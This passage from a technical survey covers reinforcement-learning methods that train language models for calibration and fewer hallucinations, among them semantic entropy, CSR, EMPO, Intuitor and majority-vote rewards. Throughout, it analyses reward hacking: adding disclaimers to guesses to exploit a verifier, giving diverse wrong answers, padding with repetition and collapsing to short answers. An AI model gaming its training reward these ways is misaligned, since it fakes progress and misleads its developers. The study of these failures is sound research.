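Hedged answers create the opposite opportunity. Suppose a rollout reads "1911, but I don't know for certain". A verifier might check for the right date before it checks for "I don't know", giving the rollout 1 if the date is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average reward is then p, the probability that the date is right. With a penalty of 1, a plain answer averages 2p − 1 and an abstention earns 0, so the hedge beats both for every p between 0 and 1. The best policy under this verifier is to guess every time and add a disclaimer, so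 the penalty no longer discourages guessing. Checking for "I don't know" first would remove the advantage, since every hedged rollout would earn 0, but the reported results would then count a hedged false date as an abstention.

Most of these studies guard against such hedges by requiring a fixed answer format. Both Wei and colleagues and Song and colleagues have their models put the final answer in a marked box, separate from the reasoning. Wei and colleagues also prompt the judge to give 0 to any prediction that contradicts itself. Bottman and Oblomkov require a final line containing either a number or "I don't know", and count anything they cannot parse as a wrong answer.

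Strict answer formats can miss valid refusals. Song and colleagues count a refusal only if the box contains the exact words "I don't know", so a model that correctly explains that a problem lacks a necessary number gets no credit. Some of the low refusal rates they measured may therefore reflect models' unfamiliarity with the phrase, and some of the improvement may come from learning it.

### One penalty, one model

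A fixed penalty trains a model for one level of caution, but users need different levels. A doctor may want answers only above 90% confidence, while someone trying to remember a film's title may accept 30%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that each penalty gives a single trade-off between accuracy and the share of questions answered, and that an earlier method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for every penalty. Alternatively, the model can state its confidence and let the user choose the threshold, which works only if the stated confidence is accurate.

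## Semantic entropy as a training signal

Semantic entropy, an alternative to stated confidence, measures how much several sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning. Researchers first used it to detect unreliable answers from trained models. They have since used it and closely related measures during training as a reward, a weight on updates, a way to order the questions and a target for stated confidence.

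### From eight answers to one number

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, compute the measure in four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Ask a judge which answers mean the same. The judge is a small classifier trained to recognise entailment, and it accepts a pair only if each answer entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other.
3. Put answers that mean the same into one cluster.
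4. Compute the entropy of the clusters, SE = −Σ p_k log p_k, where p_k is the probability of cluster k.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, found that counting the answers in each cluster works about as well as summing the probabilities the model gave them, so p_k can be the share of answers in cluster k.

Suppose eight rollouts answer the question of when the town library opened. Five give 1911 in various wordings, two give 1908 and one gives 1910.

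| Cluster | Answers | Share p | −p log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | 5 | 0.625 | 0.294 |
| 1908 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.347 |
| 1910 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.260 |
| Semantic entropy | | | 0.900 |

Semantic entropy is measured in nats here because the logarithms are natural. For eight answers, it ranges from 0, when all share one meaning, to log 8, or about 2.08, when all differ in meaning.

The clustering keeps differences in wording from counting as uncertainty, whereas an entropy over strings would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as two answers. Farquhar and colleagues compared the two approaches on 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten samples per question. Their main measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), here the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is chance and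 1 is perfect separation. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy over token sequences. That is a good result for a method that needs no reference answers, though it still misranks about one pair in five.

### Where the value jumps

Every verdict in the second step is yes or no, so the entropy changes in jumps. Suppose the eighth rollout had read "around 1910" instead of "in 1910", and the judge had accepted this as equivalent to 1911. The clusters would then hold six and two answers, and the entropy would fall from 0.90 to 0.56. A reward of 1 − SE/log 8 would rise from 0.57 to 0.73, although the policy has gained no information about the library. The same reward would also favor vague answers, because eight answers of "in the early twentieth century" have an entropy of 0, however many different years the policy would have given if prompted for an exact year.

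The judge also sometimes separates answers that agree. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a television company had launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The judge treated these as different answers, and the entropy wrongly indicated a confabulation. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes two accurate accounts of heating ice that fail the two-way test because they present the information in a different order.

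Such errors are common enough to matter. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand and found that the judge was 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and 95.5% accurate on CoQA (conversational questions). Grouping eight answers that all mean the same thing takes at least seven comparisons. If errors are independent and as likely for matching pairs as for other pairs, at least one of the seven comparisons is wrong in 28% to 41% of such groups. An error that splits off a single answer raises the entropy from 0 to 0.38. A language model is not clearly a better judge. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared a language model and a dedicated entailment classifier with a human annotator's groupings, and both scored between 0.61 and 0.89 on measures where 1 is a perfect match.

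The judge's verdicts need not be transitive, either. A judge might match "1911" with "around 1911" and "around 1911" with "around 1910", yet reject "1911" and "around 1910". In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) handle this as Farquhar and colleagues do. They take the answers in order, and each answer joins the first cluster whose first member it matches, or starts a new cluster if there is no match. The entropy can therefore depend on the order of the rollouts. If "1911" comes first, "around 1910" ends up in its own cluster and the entropy is 0.64. If "around 1911" comes first, all three answers share a cluster and the entropy is 0.

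Small groups of samples also add noise. If a policy gives its main answer 80% of the time, all the answers will match in 17% of groups of eight and 41% of groups of four, and the estimated entropy of those groups will be zero. Small groups also limit how high the estimate can go. A hundred equally likely meanings have a true entropy of 4.61, but an estimate from eight samples cannot exceed 2.08. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples are often enough for detection. For an untrained Llama model, Yu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.69 with eight samples, a typical group size in training, and 0.74 with 32.

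Dividing semantic entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples gives a score between 0 and 1, as long as there is more than one sample. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a comparison of hallucination detectors, does this. Dividing by the logarithm of the observed number of clusters instead causes two problems. When all the answers agree, there is only one cluster, so the score is 0/0 and therefore undefined. The score can also rise even when the answers become less diverse. Eight answers split into clusters of 5, 2 and 1 score 0.90/log 3, or 0.82, but if the judge merges the two smaller clusters, the score rises to 0.66/log 2, or 0.95.

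Changing the formula doesn't help when every rollout gives the same false answer, a limit that Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. In four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, Cherif found slightly higher entropy for correct answers than for false ones, the reverse of the expected pattern. He attributes this to the models repeating common misconceptions when wrong and phrasing correct answers in varied ways. But if the correct answers differed only in phrasing, a good judge would have put them in one cluster, so clustering errors may also have contributed. The experiment used only 50 questions per domain, and 93% of the science answers were false, which left three or four correct ones per model for comparison.

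### Smoother measures

Replacing the judge's yes or no with a degree of similarity removes the jumps. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* proposes converting each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers.

Kernel language entropy keeps the entropy formula but applies it to a matrix of pairwise similarities. One scales the matrix so that its eigenvalues add up to 1 and computes −Σ λ_i log λ_i over the eigenvalues λ_i. If answers in the same cluster have similarity 1 and all others 0, the eigenvalues are the cluster shares, and the result equals semantic entropy. In the library example, the result now depends smoothly on how similar the 1910 answer is to the five that say 1911, if the 1908 answers remain unrelated to both:

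| Similarity of "1910" to "1911" | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.56 |

Smooth measures can miss small differences in wording that make an answer false. For example, two sentences that differ only in the year are likely to have very similar embeddings, so a smooth measure may show little uncertainty where a yes-or-no judge would have detected the disagreement.

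No one appears to have used kernel language entropy as a reward. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested it and two other smooth measures in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails*, but only to scale the size of updates.

### Paying for agreement only when the answer is right

Semantic entropy gives one value for a whole group of rollouts, so it is useless as a direct reward in GRPO. If all eight rollouts receive −0.90, subtracting the group mean removes it. A usable reward has to vary between rollouts, for example with the number of others that agree with each one. EMPO and other methods that train without reference answers reward agreement whether or not the shared answer is correct. In Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), Yu and colleagues use the reference answer to decide whether agreement should raise or lower the reward.

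For rollout j in a group of K, let Q_j be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and let s_ji be 1 if a judge finds that rollouts j and i mean the same and 0 otherwise. The semantic calibration reward is

r_cal(j) = −(1/(K − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} CE(s_ji, Q_j),

where CE(s, Q) = −Q log s − (1 − Q) log(1 − s) is the cross-entropy. As s is always 0 or 1, a mismatch would require the logarithm of 0, so Yu and colleagues first move s to ε or 1 − ε for a small ε. Each comparison then contributes log(1 − ε) if agreement matches correctness and log ε if it does not. They show that the sum therefore reduces exactly to

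r_cal(j) = log ε + log((1 − ε)/ε) × [Q_j a_j + (1 − Q_j)(1 − a_j)],

where a_j is the share of the other rollouts that agree with rollout j. In the actual training runs they drop the constants and keep only the bracket. A correct rollout earns its agreement rate a_j, and an incorrect one earns 1 − a_j. The full reward adds this to the binary correctness reward with a weight λ:

R_j = Q_j + λ [Q_j a_j + (1 − Q_j)(1 − a_j)].

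CSR compares rollouts in pairs rather than clustering them, so their order does not matter, and changing the verdict on one pair changes a rollout's reward by only λ/(K − 1).

The calibration term cannot do the job alone. Averaged over a group in which a share α of the rollouts is correct, the bracket equals

α × (mean agreement of correct rollouts) + (1 − α) × (1 − mean agreement of incorrect rollouts).

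When α is small, the second part dominates, and it is largest when all the wrong answers differ. Yu and colleagues conclude that a policy with low accuracy can then earn the reward by giving diverse wrong answers and has no incentive to find the right one.

The rewards of individual rollouts reveal a stronger effect, because a wrong answer that no other rollout gives always earns the maximum of 1. Suppose the library did open in 1911:

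| Rollouts | Agreement rate | Calibration term alone | Full reward, λ = 0.8 | Full reward, λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 (five) | 4/7 | 0.57 | 1.46 | 1.69 |
| 1908 (two) | 1/7 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| 1910 (one) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Group mean | | 0.70 | 1.18 | 1.46 |

With the calibration term alone, the correct rollouts score below the group mean even though they are the majority, so GRPO would make them less likely. This happened when Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model on this term without the correctness reward. Its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 training examples.

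Adding the correctness reward prevents any wrong answer from outscoring a correct one, as long as λ is at most 1. But Yu and colleagues raise λ from 0.8 to 1.2 during training, reasoning that the calibration term is less dangerous once correct rollouts are common. At 1.2, a wrong answer that no other rollout shares earns 1.2, while a correct answer earns 1 + 1.2a. The correct answer scores higher only if a exceeds 1/6. In a group of eight, this requires at least two other rollouts to give the same answer. If only one or two rollouts are right and the wrong ones all differ, the update makes the correct answer less likely.

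Such groups may not be rare, since the trained Llama model answered only 27% of HotpotQA questions correctly and the method encourages wrong answers to differ. Capping λ at 1 would remove the problem and probably do little harm, since in a comparison on Qwen the final ECE was 0.115 with the rising S-shaped schedule, 0.118 with a constant weight and 0.125 with a linear increase.

### What CSR changed in the models

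Yu and colleagues trained three open models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions with groups of eight. They tested them without documents on HotpotQA and on three datasets not used in training: TriviaQA, MS MARCO and NQ-Open. At test time they sampled 16 answers per question and converted semantic entropy into a confidence of exp(−SE), which is 1 for a unanimous group and 0.41 for the 5, 2 and 1 split. RLCR, which Damani and colleagues introduced, instead rewards an accurate stated confidence alongside a correct answer, so they evaluated it on the confidence it stated. These are averages over the four datasets:

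| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 41.6% | 0.173 | 0.747 |
| | Correctness only | 44.9% | 0.186 | 0.767 |
| | RLCR | 40.5% | 0.163 | 0.702 |
| | CSR | 43.0% | 0.108 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 33.2% | 0.259 | 0.788 |
| | Correctness only | 33.8% | 0.258 | 0.782 |
| | RLCR | 35.6% | 0.199 | 0.703 |
| | CSR | 32.9% | 0.111 | 0.868 |
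| Mistral-7B-Instruct | None | 42.9% | 0.201 | 0.743 |
| | Correctness only | 44.3% | 0.206 | 0.748 |
| | RLCR | 41.0% | 0.184 | 0.675 |
| | CSR | 44.3% | 0.130 | 0.805 |

CSR improves calibration and discrimination for every model, and its accuracy stays within two points of correctness-only training. On HotpotQA itself, the Llama model's ECE fell from 0.295 to 0.098 and its AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.913. Its accuracy rose from 19% to 27%, compared with 31% for correctness-only training.

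The comparisons of CSR with the untrained model and with correctness-only training are fair, because all three use the same 16-sample procedure. The comparison with RLCR is less fair. Yu and colleagues judged RLCR on a single answer per question, but when they computed AUROC for the sampled methods, they counted a question as correct if at least half of the 16 answers were right. A question whose answers all differ can never meet that condition, so agreement among the answers partly determines the label it is supposed to predict. Even the untrained models beat RLCR on AUROC in the table. Rewarding Doubt, another method that trains stated confidence, came close to CSR on Mistral, with an ECE of 0.133 and an AUROC of 0.802, but its accuracy was much lower because it often declined to answer.

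There is good evidence that CSR did more than fit its own measure of uncertainty. Yu and colleagues computed confidence in four other ways from the same samples, and CSR had better averages than the untrained model and correctness-only training in 23 of 24 comparisons. They also replaced the language-model judge with a simple test of word overlap in both training and evaluation. The average ECE changed by less than 0.01, but the AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.06. The largest losses were on MS MARCO for Qwen and Mistral, presumably because answers there are full sentences and paraphrases share few words.

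However, CSR does not make a single answer much more likely to be true. About two thirds of Qwen's answers were wrong both before and after training, but afterwards the wrong answers agreed with one another less often, so repeated sampling exposes them. In effect, the reward turns consistent errors into confabulations, which semantic entropy can detect. To benefit from this, a system has to sample repeatedly, compare the answers (120 pairs for 16 samples) and withhold those with low agreement. When Yu and colleagues withheld answers to the questions with the lowest confidence scores and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all possible cut-offs, Qwen scored 0.555 after CSR and 0.507 after correctness-only training.

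### Semantic entropy as a weight on updates

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEED-GRPO*, leave the reward alone and use semantic entropy to decide how much the policy should learn from each prompt. They multiply every advantage in the group by the same factor:

new A_i = A_i × f(α × SE/log G),

where G is the group size, α sets the strength and f shrinks the advantages as entropy rises. For mathematics problems they put answers in the same cluster if the final results are identical. They argue that varied answers indicate a problem beyond the model's current ability, where a large update risks fitting noise.

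This weight reduces the influence of lucky guesses. If one rollout is right and the other seven give seven different wrong answers, the entropy is at its maximum and the update shrinks most. But the weight is never negative, so it cannot reverse the direction of an update, and a lucky guess still becomes more likely. An abstention still receives no reward.

Chen and colleagues used a linear function with α = 0.02, so the effect should be tiny. If that function is f(x) = 1 − x, the advantages shrink by at most 2%. In the library example, the factor is 0.991 with three clusters and 0.995 with two, so the jump in entropy also makes little difference.

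It is hard to credit the semantic-entropy weight with the reported gains. Chen and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and report an average of 56.6% over five benchmarks, against 51.4% for Dr. GRPO, the same kind of training without the weight. The 56.6% comes from their best run, which trained for 928 steps, while the Dr. GRPO model trained for 400. Three runs averaged 54.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. After 384 steps, the weighted version was 1.4 points ahead on the MATH benchmark and 3.3 points behind on AIME 2024, a difference of one problem out of 30.

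The paper's printed formula for estimating the entropy is also odd because it averages −log p_k over the clusters without weighting each by its size. If each cluster's probability is its share of the answers, a group that splits seven to one scores 1.11 and a group that splits four to four scores 0.69, so a single stray answer produces a higher uncertainty score than an even split.

Zhang and colleagues object that such weights, which reduce updates for high-entropy prompts, take effect only where there is something to learn. Two groups of eight responses can each split evenly between two answers and so have the same entropy of 0.69. If one of the two answers is correct, the rewards vary as much as possible and the group is highly informative. If both are wrong, every advantage is zero and there is no update to reduce. Zhang and colleagues instead propose weights that measure how far apart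 the responses are in meaning, using either the average cosine distance between pairs or each cluster's distance from the group's centre. They combine either measure with a second factor that increases the update when rewards vary widely.

They compared these weights on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, and HotpotQA:

| Weight on updates | NarrativeQA accuracy | HotpotQA exact match |
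|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 37.1% |
| Semantic entropy | 71.8% | 44.2% |
| Kernel language entropy | 72.0% | 44.3% |
| Cosine distance and reward spread | 72.6% | 46.8% |
| Distance to centre and reward spread | 73.8% | 47.3% |

Semantic entropy clearly improved results here despite the objection. Kernel language entropy did no better than semantic entropy. The differences were well within the variation between runs, and it scored slightly lower on the MATH500 benchmark (67.5% against 68.5%). Removing the jumps made no visible difference when the measure was used only to scale updates. The two new weights did better, but part of their lead may come from the reward-spread factor, which the entropy weights lacked.

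### Ordering the training questions

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) computes semantic entropy once, before reinforcement learning begins. The method uses the initial policy to sample answers to every training question, sorts the questions from low to high entropy and trains the policy on them in stages. Suppose the policy gives the same result eight times on one question, splits its eight answers 5, 2 and 1 among three results on another, and gives eight different results on a third. The entropies are 0, 0.90 and 2.08, so the policy trains on the questions in that order.

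The method is meant to keep the policy's answers from losing diversity too early, and its reported reasoning scores on six benchmarks are higher than those of other entropy-based methods. It also restricts changes to certain tokens, so the ordering accounts for only part of the improvement.

Entropy is a reasonable guide to difficulty. Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.73 between semantic entropy and success rate on MATH problems and −0.44 on harder olympiad problems. Shared misconceptions are again the exception. If all eight rollouts make the same mistake, the problem has an entropy of 0 and goes into the first stage as one of the easiest, where it provides no training signal because all the rewards are equal. The ordering also reflects the initial policy, so it becomes outdated during training.

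### A target for stated confidence

Yu and colleagues avoided using a model's stated confidence because they found it unstable. A Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model trained with RLCR assigned substantial probability to several different confidence values for one fixed answer. Its stated confidence also differed between responses that gave the same answer in different words. Across many groups of equivalent rollouts, stated confidence varied widely and did not correspond to the number of rollouts that agreed.

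This evidence comes from one model and one training method, but the problem is real. Answers to the same question that share a meaning are either all right or all wrong, so differences in their confidence cannot help distinguish right answers from wrong ones and only add to the average squared error. If two rollouts give the same correct answer with 90% and 50% confidence, the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.13. If both had given the average confidence, 70%, the mean would have been 0.09.

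Instability does not prove that semantic entropy is the better measure for every purpose. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that semantic entropy, sequence likelihood and stated confidence describe different things and may rank answers differently.

One way to connect them is to train the policy to report its agreement rate. Yu and colleagues describe two methods, FUT and RLMF, that derive a target from the consistency of sampled answers and train the model to express it as a stated confidence or a hedge, while leaving the answers largely unchanged. In the library example, a natural target is each cluster's share of the rollouts, which is 63% for the five with the answer 1911, whatever their wording, and 25% for the two with 1908. Entropy would be a poorer target because it gives one value for the whole question,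 so 1911, 1908 and 1910 would all get the same confidence.

This target needs no reference answer, but if all eight rollouts repeat the same misconception, it trains the policy to state that misconception with 100% confidence.

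## Rewarding certainty without reference answers

Several methods use the policy's certainty, or the agreement among its rollouts, as the entire reward. Researchers designed them to improve reasoning on questions without reference answers, so the experiments measure accuracy rather than false statements or abstentions. These rewards matter for hallucination because a confident answer receives the same reward whether it is true or false.

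### Six measures of certainty

Four of the rewards use the policy's token probabilities. A rollout has T tokens, y_1 to y_T. Let π_t be the policy's distribution for token t given everything before it, H_t the entropy of that distribution, and V the vocabulary size. The last two rewards compare the final answers in a group of G rollouts.

| Reward | Value for one rollout |
|---|---|
| Token entropy | −(1/T) Σ_t H_t |
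| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σ_t log π_t(y_t) |
| Sequence probability | π_1(y_1) × π_2(y_2) × … × π_T(y_T) |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ_t KL(U ‖ π_t) = −(1/(TV)) Σ_t Σ_j log(V π_t(j)) |
| Majority vote | 1 if the answer is the most common one in the group, otherwise 0 |
| Cluster share | number of rollouts with the same meaning, divided by G |

U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), which is 0 when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more.

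*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) matches these formulas to published methods. EM-RL, an entropy-minimisation method, uses the first two, and RLSC uses sequence probability. Intuitor, introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), uses self-certainty. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) uses the majority vote. EMPO (Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization), introduced in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), uses cluster share.

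The token measures can disagree about which of two distributions is more certain. Here are three distributions over a vocabulary of four tokens:

| Next-token probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.71 | 2.42 |

In the third row, the policy favors two tokens equally, yet its self-certainty is the highest of the three. Self-certainty mostly measures how low a probability the policy gives to the unlikely tokens. It has no upper limit, because it tends to infinity as any token's probability approaches 0, whereas entropy cannot fall below 0.

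The two group measures are easier to compare on the eight answers to the library question:

| Answer | Majority vote | Advantage | Cluster share | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 (five) | 1 | +0.77 | 0.625 | +0.76 |
| 1908 (two) | 0 | −1.29 | 0.25 | −1.07 |
| 1910 (one) | 0 | −1.29 | 0.125 | −1.68 |

Unlike semantic entropy, cluster share varies between rollouts, so GRPO doesn't cancel it. The average cluster share in a group is Σ p_k², which reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when the entropy is 0.

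Either reward treats "I don't know" as one more answer. When a policy has not learned an answer, its guesses tend to differ while its abstentions match, so two abstentions would win the vote against six different dates. Favoring abstention in such cases seems useful, but a policy that gave the same reply to every question, whether "I don't know" or "1911", would also earn the maximum reward.

### Why certainty might track correctness

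Zhang, Wu and colleagues start from the finding that semantic entropy tends to be lower when a model is right. They also cite image classifiers, whose accuracy in a new domain can improve when training lowers their entropy on unlabelled pictures. They argue that a well-pretrained model's consistent outputs are more likely to be correct, so rewarding consistency should bring out reasoning the model already has. EM-RL has a similar motivation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that also covers later work, describes EM-RL as drawing out underappreciated abilities by concentrating probability on the model's most confident outputs.

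Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that models are less confident on unfamiliar tasks, and that self-certainty works well for picking the best of many candidate answers. They expected a policy trained to increase self-certainty to write out its reasoning in more detail until it was confident in its answer.

TTRL assumes that the majority answer across many rollouts is usually more accurate than the answer from a single rollout. This requires errors to be independent, but errors in rollouts from the same policy aren't always independent. Yang and colleagues list correlated errors, miscalibration and reward exploitation as the risks of feedback that depends less on independent evidence.

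### What EMPO and Intuitor gained

Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen base models on 20,000 mathematics problems or 18,000 general reasoning questions, without using the answers. For comparison, they trained the same models with GRPO and a correctness reward. The mathematics figures below are averages over five benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and GPQA is one on graduate-level science.

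| Model and test | Untrained | Five examples in the prompt | EMPO | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 28.1% | not reported | 42.1% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 30.7% | not reported | 48.1% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU-Pro | 6.8% | 35.3% | 34.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 32.1% | 46.8% | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 32.7% | 51.4% | 58.8% | 59.6% |
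| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 15.9% | 23.5% | 28.8% | 33.8% |

EMPO's gains are large, but showing the untrained 7B model five worked examples (third column) closes most of the gap on MMLU-Pro, and for the 3B model it works slightly better than EMPO. Much of the improvement probably comes from learning to answer in the expected form. With the 7B model, EMPO leads the correctness reward on mathematics because it solved three more of the 40 problems on AMC 23. The correctness reward was marginally ahead on the other four benchmarks together.

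Zhang, Wu and colleagues also measured how often at least one of k attempts succeeds. Training with either EMPO or the correctness reward improved this rate when k was small. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the untrained model matched the trained models and sometimes did better. The researchers conclude that training made the model better at selecting reasoning it could already produce.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with seven rollouts per problem. They compared Intuitor with a correctness reward and with a TTRL-style vote. They tested the models on two mathematics benchmarks and two coding benchmarks from outside the training domain.

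| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correctness | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

The Intuitor paper describes the method as matching the correctness reward on mathematics, although it is 2 to 3 points behind in these results. Its better results on code are more surprising. One explanation in the paper is that self-certainty rewards the whole text rather than only the final answer, which encourages the policy to reason before it writes code. However, the gain on LiveCodeBench is fragile. It disappeared with a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model, and the 7B model scored 19.0% with Intuitor and 20.0% with the correctness reward.

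An equal mixture of the self-certainty and correctness advantages scored slightly below the correctness reward alone. Training for one epoch with Intuitor and then one with the correctness reward did better, reaching 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% for two epochs with the correctness reward.

### One update at its optimum

He and colleagues show mathematically why agreement rewards strengthen whatever the policy already prefers. Suppose an update maximises

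E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_k),

where π_k is the current policy, r is the majority-vote reward, which stays fixed during the update, and β sets the cost of moving away from π_k. Define

π*(y) = π_k(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of 0 when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

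A rollout with the majority answer has r = 1 and every other rollout has r = 0. If the majority answer had total probability p before the update, its new probability is therefore

p* = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Dividing p* by 1 − p* shows that the update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is correct.

Suppose a policy gives a wrong answer with probability 0.40, the right one with probability 0.35 and some third answer otherwise. With β = 1, each update multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 2.72:

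| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After one update | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| After two | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| After three | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The policy is now nearly certain to give an answer that started with a lead of five percentage points. Semantic entropy has fallen from 1.08 to 0.30, so a detector based on disagreement would now miss an error it might have caught at the start. CSR rewards agreement only for correct answers and trains the policy away from agreement on wrong ones.

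Using cluster share as the reward sharpens the answer distribution more gently at first. The same update multiplies the odds of the wrong answer against the right one by e^((0.40 − 0.35)/β), or about 1.05 with β = 1, and this factor grows as the gap between the two shares widens. EMPO also skips prompts whose semantic entropy is very high or very low, partly to prevent reward hacking. The lower threshold stops the sharpening once the rollouts nearly agree, whether the majority answer is right or wrong.

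### What the theorem assumes

Real training takes a small step towards the optimum, then samples again and holds a new vote. He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability still converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same throughout and every update increases its probability by at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. If each update reached the optimum, the probability left for other answers would eventually be multiplied by about e^(−1/β) each time. They sketch a proof for rewards other than the majority vote, and note that self-certainty needs a separate analysis.

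They tested the theorem on four MATH problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 rollouts per update. The majority answer never changed, and its probability rose from 7–15% to above 98% after 50 updates.

The first assumption is much less safe with an ordinary group size. In the example above, the right answer would win a vote among eight rollouts about 44% of the time, if ties are broken at random and the remaining answers all differ. Whichever answer wins the early votes gains a lead, so chance can determine which answer the policy becomes certain of.

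He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH problems for 100 epochs, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the policy's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong and only became more certain. In the other three, the answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. For the two problems that improved, the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct during training even though the policy's most likely answer was not.

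### Accuracy rises, then falls

In their larger experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, sampling eight responses per problem. They compared five rewards: majority vote, self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability and sequence probability. Accuracy on three competition benchmarks rose at first, and for a while training on the majority vote matched or exceeded training on reference answers. Accuracy then fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising, a clear case of reward hacking.

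They varied the sampling temperature, the number of rollouts, the drift penalty and the number of policy updates between rounds of sampling. With 32 rollouts per problem, training on the majority vote collapsed within 180 steps. With eight or fewer, it lasted a full pass through the data without collapsing. The drift penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Combining the most stable settings delayed it to around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes. They conclude that collapse is a fundamental limit, although they report in an appendix that training on self-certainty with a drift penalty did not collapse but barely improved.

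Sharpening alone does not explain the fall, because the majority answers must also have changed. If every problem had kept its first majority answer, accuracy on the training problems would have risen to the share of problems with a correct majority and stayed there. But when He and colleagues trained seven models on the majority vote, the rewards eventually matched those a reference answer would have given for fewer than 1% of rollouts. Nearly all rollouts then agreed on wrong answers, including on problems the models had once got right, so the theorem's first assumption had failed. Because the policy sees each problem only once per pass, most of the damage to its answers on any one problem comes from updates on other problems.

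How soon training collapses depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a 1.5B Qwen model already trained on reasoning examples remained stable throughout. Qwen3-4B collapsed before Qwen3-1.7B, so larger models are not always more stable. He et al. use the time to collapse to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary training with reference answers. Models that last longer gain more, and measuring the collapse takes less than a fifth of the tokens needed for that training.

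### How policies earn certainty cheaply

Each reward's formula allows a particular failure. Sequence probability is the product of token probabilities, none greater than 1, so extra tokens can never raise it. A careful 100-token solution with probability 0.99 per token scores 0.37, while a two-token answer with probability 0.70 per token scores 0.49. In He and colleagues' experiment, the policy learned to give very short answers. Zhao and colleagues saw the same collapse in Qwen2.5-3B when they used the logarithm of this probability.

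Dividing by length removes the penalty for long texts but lets the policy raise its reward by padding. Suppose a 20-token answer has an average log-probability of −0.5. If the policy appends 180 tokens of repetition at −0.01 each, the average rises to −0.06 although the answer has not changed. He et al. found repetitive padding under both average log-probability and token entropy. When Zhao et al. used token entropy to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already tended to repeat itself, the model ended up producing the same character for every prompt.

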